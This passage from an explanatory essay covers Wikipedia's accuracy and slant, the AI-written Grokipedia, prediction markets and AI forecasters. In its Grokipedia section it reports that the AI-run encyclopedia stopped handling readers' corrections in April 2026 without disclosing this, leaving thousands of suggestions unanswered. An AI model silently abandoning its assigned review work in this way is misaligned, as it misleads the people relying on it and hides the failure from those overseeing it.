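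The 3.3% figure measures inconsistency, not errors. If two articles give different ages for Costa, at least one is wrong, but the count doesn't show which. The count also misses mistakes about facts that only one article states and mistakes that every article repeats. Judging whether Wikipedia is unusually inconsistent would require the same test on another encyclopedia. The paper's figures for individual subjects, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, need even more caution because they appear to include facts that CLAIRE flagged but nobody confirmed.

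### Political slant

Accuracy checks are poor at detecting slant, because an article can be correct in every sentence and still favour one side. In a study published in 2018, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured slant using phrases that, according to earlier research, one American party used much more than the other in Congress. For example, Republicans tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". They counted such phrases in 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics, with one article in each pair from Wikipedia and the other from Britannica.

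Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards Democratic phrasing, and they were also further from the centre whichever way they leaned. The gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. Wikipedia's articles contained more partisan phrases largely because they were longer, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed.

Heavily revised articles differ from neglected ones in many ways besides the number of revisions, so comparing the two doesn't establish that revision removes slant. An earlier paper by the same economists suggests that much of the change came from new articles instead. In 2012 they reported that Wikipedia's political coverage had started out leaning Democratic and had moved close to the centre on average, mainly because editors added articles that leaned the other way. Most individual articles kept roughly their original slant. Opposite slants cancelled out across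 the encyclopedia, which doesn't help someone who reads only one article.

### Do politically mixed teams write better articles?

If Sunstein's worry about like-minded groups applies to editors, articles written by people from both political sides should be better. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this on more than 200,000 English Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; journal version 2019).

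The researchers inferred each editor's politics from the articles that person contributed to. Editors who contributed mostly to articles in Wikipedia's category on American conservatism scored close to +1, those who contributed mostly to articles on American liberalism scored close to −1, and those who wrote little on either stayed near 0. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores. To check the scores, the researchers asked 500 editors about their party allegiance and received 118 replies. Only 28 were usable for the comparison, and in these the correlation between score and stated allegiance was 0.35. The scores are therefore a rough guide to politics, and may partly reflect which topics interest people.

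The researchers measured quality with a program that Wikimedia staff had trained on editors' ratings of articles. It sorts articles into six classes, from "stub" to "featured article", and matches the human rating 63% of the time. It doesn't check facts, so a high score means that an article resembles those that editors rate highly.

More polarised teams had better-rated articles in all three subjects, after the researchers controlled for the article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for political articles and about two for science and social issues. Polarisation was measured as variance, and a variance of one requires half the team at each political extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was 0.04. At the published rate, a rise of that size would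 multiply the odds by about 1.12.

The talk pages suggest how disagreement might help. Polarised teams argued more but less abusively, and they covered a narrower range of topics in more varied language. They also cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. One survey respondent admitted that a fierce conflict over a page related to homosexuality had improved the article. When a lone editor faced a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter and often ended in a ban.

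None of this shows that adding opponents to a team would improve its article. Editors choose what to work on, and those willing to cooperate with the other side may be better editors anyway. Important articles may also attract careful writers as well as people from both parties. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled teams might not show the same pattern. They also found that the more editors an article has, the closer their average politics is to neutral, but this would happen to some extent even if editors picked articles at random, because averages of larger groups vary less.

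### Effects on scientists and judges

Two randomised trials by the innovation researcher Neil Thompson and his colleagues give better evidence of cause and effect, though on the different question of whether Wikipedia changes what professionals write. In one, Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, published a randomly chosen half and kept the rest as a control group. They then compared the wording of later journal papers with both sets and estimated that Wikipedia influenced roughly one in every 300 words in related scientific papers. Papers that the new articles cited also gained citations.

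In a later trial, law students wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers again published a randomly chosen half. Having a published article increased judges' citations of a case by more than 20%. The increase came mainly from the High Court, whose judges have heavier caseloads than those in the higher courts. The wording of judgments also became more like that of the published articles.

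The uptake in these trials is remarkable because nobody asked the judges or scientists to consult Wikipedia. A judge who finds a relevant precedent sooner may decide a case better, but citation counts don't measure the quality of judgment. The trials also used articles written by people with training in the subject. The same influence would be worrying if one side in a lawsuit had rewritten the article on a precedent just before the hearing.

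### Decline, capture and empty wikis

Wikipedia's procedures depend on enough people to carry them out. The number of active editors on the English edition, those making at least five edits a month, peaked at about 51,000 in 2007, fell to about 31,000 by 2013 and later levelled off. Aaron Halfaker and three colleagues argued in 2013 that the defences against bad edits had partly caused the decline. As vandalism grew, editors built tools to reject changes in seconds, and with these tools they also rejected more first edits from well-meaning newcomers, who then left. The rules also became harder to change, especially for newer editors.

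TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of this analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*. They found similar patterns, so the problem doesn't seem limited to Wikipedia. Magnus got similar results in 2008, a year after the number of editors peaked, and in 2023, even though fewer editors should mean slower repairs. But his test used 36 errors in articles about famous philosophers, so it would probably not detect a modest slowdown, and it doesn't cover obscure pages.

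The Croatian edition failed differently, because a small group of like-minded administrators controlled it for about a decade until 2020. They blocked users and locked pages to stop editors who objected to nationalist content, including articles that played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students not to rely on the site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published a critical assessment only in 2021, after the wider community of editors had banned one of the leading administrators.

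The Croatian Wikipedia had much the same formal rules as other editions. But a request for comment is useless if the people who close it belong to the group being criticised, and a small edition has few uninvolved editors. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill later compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which had escaped a similar takeover. They pointed to differences in how attractive each edition was as a target, how open it was to new administrators, and whether it relied on formal procedures or personal ties.

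Most wikis never grow large enough for anyone to want to capture them. Hill compared eight early attempts to build an online encyclopedia with volunteers, and only Wikipedia attracted contributors on a mass scale. Its predecessor Nupedia, also among the eight, required articles to pass several stages of expert review and finished about two dozen before closing in 2003. Hill thought Wikipedia benefited from a familiar goal, since people already knew what an encyclopedia article looks like, and from making small contributions easy.

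In June 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* invited readers to rewrite an editorial on the Iraq war. It closed the page within two days, after users posted obscene images. Even without the vandals, readers who disagreed about the war would have had no shared model to work from and no sources that could settle what the newspaper's opinion should be.

Studies of Wikipedia's accuracy describe the project that survived, so they support the claim that open editing can produce a good reference work but don't show how often it does. The first problem for an organisation that starts a wiki today is likely to be a lack of contributors.

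### Wikipedia and AI-written encyclopedias

The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia in some months of 2025 were about 8% lower than in 2024. The foundation and outside researchers partly blame AI search tools, which answer questions without sending people to the source. This matters for accuracy because editors start out as readers, and someone who reads a mistake in an AI summary can't correct it there. The ecologist Ian Ramjohn, for instance, told Scientific American that he began editing in 2004 by fixing an outdated page about the government of Trinidad and Tobago.

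AI also gives the remaining editors more text to check. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could skip the usual week of discussion when deleting pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references or a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. By August 2026, DiResta and Robertson had described Wikipedia as blocking AI submissions (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). But editors have to recognise AI text first, and they report struggling to keep up with it.

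Language models may be more useful to Wikipedia as checkers. Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced editors a browser extension that highlighted possible contradictions, and the editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour than with their usual tools. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions.

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model Grok writes and edits. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, but it began largely as a copy. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles in the first days and found that more than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. (Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia's commercial arm but did this study independently.)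 Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that human editors had heavily documented or recently disputed, as measured by references and reverts.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles citing at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist, October 2025 | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
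| Citations per 1,000 words in 1,000 heavily edited articles, September 2026 | 34.0 | 21.8 | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Share of those citations that point to academic work | about 27% | about 10% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |

The measure in the first row is biased towards Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's own editors wrote the blacklist. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used reliability scores that combine outside ratings, and Wikipedia again did better, with 27.4% of its citations going to higher-scoring sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The two studies seem to conflict on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link led to Google Books or there was no link. They also studied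 a later version of Grokipedia and only heavily edited topics.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) tested Musk's claim about bias on the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A language classifier estimated whether each sentence seemed to be written by a supporter of conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53% of Democrats' did. The politicians' voting records explained the difference. Politicians with more conservative records had biographies that read as more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia seemed to exaggerate the politics of both sides, and it showed no extra favour to candidates in races where Musk's political committee had spent money.

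The classifier can't distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one. Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That may describe DeWine's views fairly, but the classifier treats it as strong evidence of a conservative author. The study also uses Wikipedia as its baseline, so it shows how far the two encyclopedias differ but can't establish which is closer to neutral.

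None of these comparisons had experts check the articles' facts, as *Nature* did in 2005, so they don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. They do show that the two handle corrections differently. Readers of Grokipedia can only suggest a change, which Grok then accepts or rejects. At first, the median decision took about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson found that decisions stopped around 24 April 2026, and that none of roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after that date had changed. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including several pointing out that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June.

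## Pooling forecasts through prices and polls

Forecasts, unlike rival versions of an encyclopedia article, can be combined into a single number, which can later be checked against the outcome. Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading. In a forecasting poll, people state probabilities and a program averages and adjusts them.

### How trading sets a price

Most large markets use an order book, a public list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) explains how this works on Kalshi, which opened in 2021 as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. In May 2025, Kalshi users could bet on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A "yes" contract paid $1 if they had, and a "no" contract paid $1 if they hadn't. The best offers were 32 cents for yes and 72 cents for no.

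Someone who thought the probability was 40% could accept the 32-cent offer and expect to gain 8 cents per contract, or about 6.5 cents after Kalshi's fee. Or they could post their own offer to buy yes at 30 cents. Someone else could then buy no for 70 cents, since the two buyers together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. Posting an offer gets a better price, but there may be no taker.

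The price moves as traders use up the offers. Only $33.60 worth of yes contracts was on sale at 32 cents, but another $3,336 worth was on sale at 33 cents. A bettor with $40 could therefore have raised the best offer by one cent, but would have needed thousands of dollars to raise it by two. The order book also gives a range instead of a single probability. The 72-cent offer for no came from someone willing to pay 28 cents for yes, so the probability lay between 28% and 32%. Kalshi's website displayed 28%, the price of the last trade.

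Even a single price may not equal the traders' average belief, because it also depends on how much each trader stakes. In a simple model from 2006, the economist Charles Manski assumed that traders ignore risk and bet everything they have. Under those assumptions, a price *p* fits any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², so a price of 70 cents could reflect an average belief anywhere from 49% to 91%. In later models with more cautious traders, the price is closer to the average belief. Because the answer depends on the model, data are needed to determine whether a price of 70 cents means 70%.

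### Hanson's market maker

An order book doesn't work if nobody posts offers, which is likely when thirty employees bet on a product's launch date. Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. It uses the formula

**C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)**

where each *q* is the number of shares in one outcome that traders have bought, and *b* is a number the operator chooses. A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of an outcome is its own term, such as e^(q₁/b), divided by the sum of all the terms.

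Suppose *b* is 100 and a market with two outcomes, yes and no, hasn't sold any shares yet. Both prices are 50%, and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader buys 50 yes shares. C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4, so the trader pays about $28.10, an average of 56 cents a share. The price of yes is now e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or about 62%. Another 50 yes shares would cost about $33.90 and raise the price to 73%.

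Each share costs a little more than the one before, so a trader who believes the probability is 62% expects to profit on every share up to that price and to lose on any share beyond it. The operator subsidizes this trading and, in a two-outcome market that starts at 50%, can lose up to *b* ln 2, which is 69.3 here. With *b* at 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to 51%, and the operator could lose 693. A larger *b* makes it harder for one person to swing the forecast, but it can also leave a handful of traders unable to move the price to their own estimate.

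### Forecasting polls

In a forecasting poll, the program that combines the answers usually discounts old forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records. It then sharpens the result, which means moving it away from 50%. Suppose three people give an event 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third has the best record and counts double. The weighted average is 72.5%. A common sharpening formula is

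**sharpened forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)**

With *a* = 2, it turns 72.5% into 87%, which is higher than any of the three forecasts.

Sharpening makes sense when forecasters know different things. If each of the three has a separate reason to expect the event, someone who knew all three reasons would be more confident than any one forecaster. If they all read the same article, sharpening makes the forecast overconfident. Organisers therefore choose *a* by testing different values on past questions.

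Organisers can reward honesty by paying or ranking people according to their Brier scores, since people worsen their expected score when they state a probability they don't believe. Contestants who care only about finishing first may still gain by exaggerating, because a bold forecast that comes true can put them ahead of the other contestants.

### The record before the billion-dollar markets

The University of Iowa opened its election market in 1988 and limited each trader to $500. In 2008 Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared its prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time.

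That same year, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that this comparison was unfair to the polls. A poll in June measures how people would vote in June, and early leads usually shrink. Once they adjusted for this, the polls predicted the results better than the market did. Iowa's traders could also read the polls, so much of their advantage over the raw polls probably came from interpreting them sensibly, and a simple statistical correction can achieve the same thing.

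Markets inside companies have fewer traders and smaller prizes, and some of the traders have reasons to please their managers. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2015 that such markets still improved on experts' forecasts at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm, with squared error up to 25% lower. Google's prices were too optimistic, but this bias shrank as experienced traders bet against it and weaker ones left.

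The best comparison of markets with forecasting polls comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events such as elections and conflicts abroad. It called the most accurate 2% or so superforecasters and grouped them into their own teams.

Over two seasons, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events through either a market with an order book or a poll. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2017 that the market beat the simple average of the poll's forecasts. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers had weighted the forecasts and made them more extreme. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence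 that the result didn't come from different kinds of people choosing each method. It is weaker evidence about real-money exchanges, because these traders competed for rank, not cash.

In a further analysis in 2024, Atanasov and his colleagues found that the choice of forecasters mattered more than the method of pooling their forecasts. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger groups of ordinary ones, while team polls and markets were statistically tied. Markets that used Hanson's market maker did better than those with an order book, especially on questions with little trading.

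Researchers have also set up markets on whether published experiments will replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues reported in 2015 that market prices were on the correct side of 50% for 29 of 41 psychology studies (71%). About 60% of those studies failed to replicate, so betting against all of them would have been nearly as accurate. In a pooled analysis of 103 findings from four such projects, the markets were right 73% of the time. But prices correlated with outcomes only slightly better (0.58) than the average answer in a survey of the researchers did (0.56), so trading added little.

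### The 2024 election

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) tested the Iowa market, PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket on a much larger scale. Their data covered more than 2,500 political markets, with over $2 billion in trades, from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange and the largest of the four.

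Jack Such, Kalshi's head of media relations, told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets" and should have measured calibration (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*). The complaint about the headline percentages is fair. If 100 contracts trade at 60 cents and 60 pay out, the prices are perfectly calibrated but only 60% of the markets were "right". A platform that lists mostly foregone conclusions will score higher without forecasting any better. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the least accurate markets were niche ones, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. After Clinton and Huang accounted for the mix of markets, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, although PredictIt still did better than both.

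However, Such was wrong to call calibration "the true way to measure accuracy". Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. DL News reports that the researchers also used Brier scores. Clinton replied that the paper was mainly about how the platforms set prices, not about accuracy.

On 62 of the 65 days before the 2024 election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1. A trader who buys Harris for 41 cents on one exchange and Trump for 56 cents on another pays 97 cents and receives $1 whichever of the two wins. Fees, stake limits and slow transfers can make a small gap not worth trading on, but these opportunities became more common as the election approached, when the most money was at stake. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price change on one day tended to reverse on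 the next, which suggests that traders were overreacting.

Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, examined which of nine platforms moved first during the same campaign. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of the price discovery. A platform can lead the others without being more accurate, so this result doesn't conflict with Polymarket's low score.

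Another paper, *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025), concludes that Polymarket predicted the 2024 election better than the polls did, particularly in the swing states. But the swing states all went to the same candidate, and most of the contracts that Clinton and Huang studied also depended on a single election. Because their outcomes were linked, thousands of such contracts provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

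### When 70 cents doesn't mean 70%

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, on subjects from football to the weather, so it doesn't rely on one election. Le compared prices with outcomes separately for each subject and for different lengths of time before settlement. He corrected the prices with the sharpening formula from forecasting polls, estimating the exponent from the data. An exponent above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and one below 1 means they were too extreme.

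The table applies his exponents for Kalshi to a contract trading at 70 cents. It shows roughly how often such a contract paid out.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Finance | 69% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance from the event. Le suggests that committed supporters of opposing candidates place large bets that cancel out, keeping the price near the middle. Weather prices were too extreme in the final hours, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecast. Le offers both explanations as hypotheses, which the data can't confirm because they don't show why anyone traded.

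The political bias also appears on Polymarket, but it is smaller. A Princeton thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), supports the general pattern with 188,509 Polymarket contracts. Contracts on the same event tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the results less certain, but the main finding held after the thesis accounted for this. Polymarket's prices also improved most on a simple reference forecast in politics, so political prices can be informative and still need sharpening.

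Cheap contracts have a similar problem. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. This is the favourite–longshot bias that Hanson had noted at racetracks. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, the two-point gap is hard to see on a chart, but buyers lose 40% of their money on average. Anyone who reads a 5-cent price as a 5% chance will tend to think the event is more likely than it is.

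### Markets against professional economists

Economic statistics allow a more direct comparison with experts, because economists publish forecasts of the same figures that people bet on. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises a survey of economists shortly before each release. The table shows the average error on the day of release, in percentage points. Kalshi has both a mean and a median forecast because its contracts cover a range of possible values.

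| Statistic | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Kalshi was better only on headline inflation, and the difference in average error was statistically significant only for the median, at the lenient 10% level. Traders can also read the economists' forecasts before they bet, so a tie doesn't show that the market would do as well without them. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Kalshi claimed in its own 2025 study an error 40.1% lower than the consensus for inflation. The figures in the table imply a reduction of 15% to 22%.

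The "perfect record" in that headline is accurate, but Kalshi's advantage over other forecasters comes from one correct call. From 2022 to mid-2025, the outcome that was most likely according to Kalshi's prices on the day before each Federal Reserve meeting always happened. Katz told Angelo that other forecasters were wrong only in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a point instead of a quarter. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's error was similar to that of the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

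The clearer benefit is speed. The New York Fed's survey appears about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices respond to news within the day and cover a whole range of outcomes. Before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, Kalshi's probability of a rate cut rose to 25% after speeches by two Fed governors and fell again after a strong jobs report.

In August 2026 Kalshi released its own, larger study, in which its markets had a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, describes this accuracy as on a par with that of superforecasters. The comparison means little unless the markets and the superforecasters answered equally hard questions, and many of Kalshi's questions are easy. In the data that Bürgi and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of Kalshi's prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

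### Does more trading bring more accuracy?

There is only limited support for the optimists' prediction that accuracy would grow with trading. Schwarz, in Asterisk, analysed markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, leaving out categories such as sports and cryptocurrency prices. Among markets that ran for at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no statistically significant relationship among shorter ones. In the 6,797 markets that he judged potentially useful, accuracy improved only until early 2025.

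Two other analyses had similar results. Clinton and Huang found that busier political markets were no more accurate than similar quiet ones. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi's contracts into five groups by volume and found the strongest longshot bias in the least traded fifth, but no steady improvement across the other four. Very thin markets are therefore somewhat worse, but beyond a modest volume, more trading doesn't reliably help.

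Schwarz, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, suggests two explanations. Popular topics may attract people who bet for fun and know little, and a market with high volume may still have few traders, each betting thousands of dollars. The jury theorem and the diversity identity are about the number of separate judgments, and one person's bet is a single judgment regardless of its size.

### Thin trading, manipulation, insiders and disputes

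Many markets still attract little money. The median contract in Kalshi's data drew $8,982 in total, even after Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts below $1,000. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged about $8,000 each in 2021. According to Asterisk, a week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 by late December. Cases did exceed that number. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but Schwarz counts several big misses among these markets.

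Thin markets are also the easiest to manipulate. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth creates easy profits for anyone who knows better, and so may attract better-informed traders. That defence works only if informed people with money notice the gap. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested whether prices recover by placing random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The bets' effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later, and were weaker in markets with more traders or with an outside source of probabilities. Traders may correct prices faster when real money is at stake.

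In 2024 a Frenchman known as Théo bet about $42 million on a Republican victory through four Polymarket accounts, and at one point held more than 20% of the shares in a Trump win. Many observers suspected manipulation. Trump won, and Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that Théo had been moving prices towards accuracy. The outcome makes manipulation a less likely explanation, but one correct bet can't show whether he was well informed or lucky. Because one person held so many of the shares, Polymarket's price also resembled the answer of a network with a dominant member.

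Insiders pose a different problem, because their trades usually make prices more accurate. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 by betting on the fall of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In April the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, announced an insider-trading case against a service member over contracts related to Maduro, according to the law firm Katten. When a leaked military secret moves a price, the forecast improves, but the target can also learn from it that something is coming. Ordinary traders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop betting, so prices would no longer reflect what they know.

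The Venezuelan bets also caused a dispute over whether the United States had "invaded" the country. If a contract's rule for deciding who won is vague, traders have to forecast how the platform will interpret it as well as what will happen, which makes the price a poor guide to the event itself. Contracts on economic statistics and election results rarely have this problem, which is one reason to trust their prices more than those of contracts on invasions or ceasefires.

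### AI forecasters

Language models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions typical of forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead on ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

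Good Judgment, which grew out of the tournament-winning project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their method. The models had also been given prediction-market prices for many of the questions, and one older model's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

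*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, compared forecasts on ForecastBench with the market price. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by copying the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its accuracy index without the price, close to the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9. Anyone who could already see the price would therefore have done worse by relying on most of the entries instead, but these results don't settle how well the few best systems would do without it.

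Metaculus runs a fairer contest, with current human forecasts that the bots can't see. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. To score the bots on each question, it divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The final score is the average over all questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which on yes-or-no questions means that the professionals had typically given the actual outcome about 22% more probability. The bots scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer, and the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

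Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than a team of the ten best. The extra bots were presumably less accurate and made similar mistakes, so combining their forecasts couldn't cancel out the errors. Small elite groups also beat large ordinary ones in the intelligence tournament.

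Forecasters in all these contests predict whether something will happen, but officials often need to know what will happen if they act. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these conditional forecasts first among the abilities that researchers still have to test in AI. They are hard to score, whether a person or a program makes them, because only one of the alternatives takes place.

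## Whether anyone acts on market forecasts

Even an accurate forecast from a prediction market improves a decision only if someone would have chosen differently without it. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor event can hire a tent for $1,000, and rain without a tent would cost $5,000. The tent is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 20%. A forecast that correctly raises the organiser's estimate from 40% to 70% is worth nothing, because the organiser would have hired the tent anyway. One that correctly lowers it from 30% to 10% saves $500 on average, but only if the organiser sees it in time and trusts it.

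### What people bet on

Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail*, reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to $24 billion in April 2026. Sport made up about 85% of the volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, where politics accounted for roughly a third and cryptocurrency prices for 18%. These totals are rough because Kalshi counts every contract at its $1 face value, even if the buyer paid 40 cents, while Polymarket counts the price paid. By one Columbia University estimate, about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume came from people trading with themselves to inflate the figures.

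Schwarz, in Asterisk, looked for markets that might be useful to someone other than the bettors. He started with about 194,000 and removed the categories he considered never useful, such as sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment, share prices and weather, which left 13,500. Software from his own company then sorted these by possible benefit, leaving 6,797. Trading in these markets totals about $466 million a month, roughly 2% of Burch's April total, though he and Burch may count volume differently.

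| Possible use | Example | Markets | Total volume | Does Schwarz find an audience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Yes: energy traders, shipping companies and news readers |
| Interpreting news | Has a war made a US recession more likely? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | Little, since other forecasts cover the same ground |
| Planning for policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Little, though he thinks tariff markets are useful |
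| Checking leaders' claims | Will Trump carry out a threatened strike on Iran? | 184 | $173 million | No |
| Producing new information | Which company will have the best AI model? | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI | Not yet, because the markets are too poor |

A few topics account for much of this volume. Interest rates make up 85% of the trading on markets for interpreting news, and speculation about the Epstein files makes up two-thirds of the trading on leaders' claims. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model depend on a ranking by user votes and cover too short a period to help a company choose a supplier.

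Schwarz calls the demand for risk markets clear, but his evidence is that certain businesses could benefit and that newspapers increasingly cite the prices. The only changed decision he documents is his own. In February 2020, he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. He also hasn't seen news organisations report a story they first found in a market, because a story usually has to be big before it attracts enough traders.

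Schwarz heads a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial reason to find the markets' audience disappointing. He ends by predicting that people will ask a chatbot instead. But he has also long advocated such markets. His views on the audience are personal judgments, though other researchers can check his volume figures.

### Why conditional prices aren't effects

In the conditional markets that Hanson proposed for futarchy, traders bet on an outcome such as economic growth in two separate markets, one for if a policy passes and one for if it fails. The organiser refunds the bets in whichever market doesn't apply. The difference between the two markets' prices isn't necessarily the policy's effect.

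That would be a mistake, because prices in a conditional market can reflect correlation rather than causation. People with high vitamin D levels, for example, live longer partly because they are richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that even a bettor who thinks vitamin D does nothing should therefore expect someone with a high level to live longer. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight had earlier compared conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses an election to show how this could lead a society governed by futarchy to choose wrongly.

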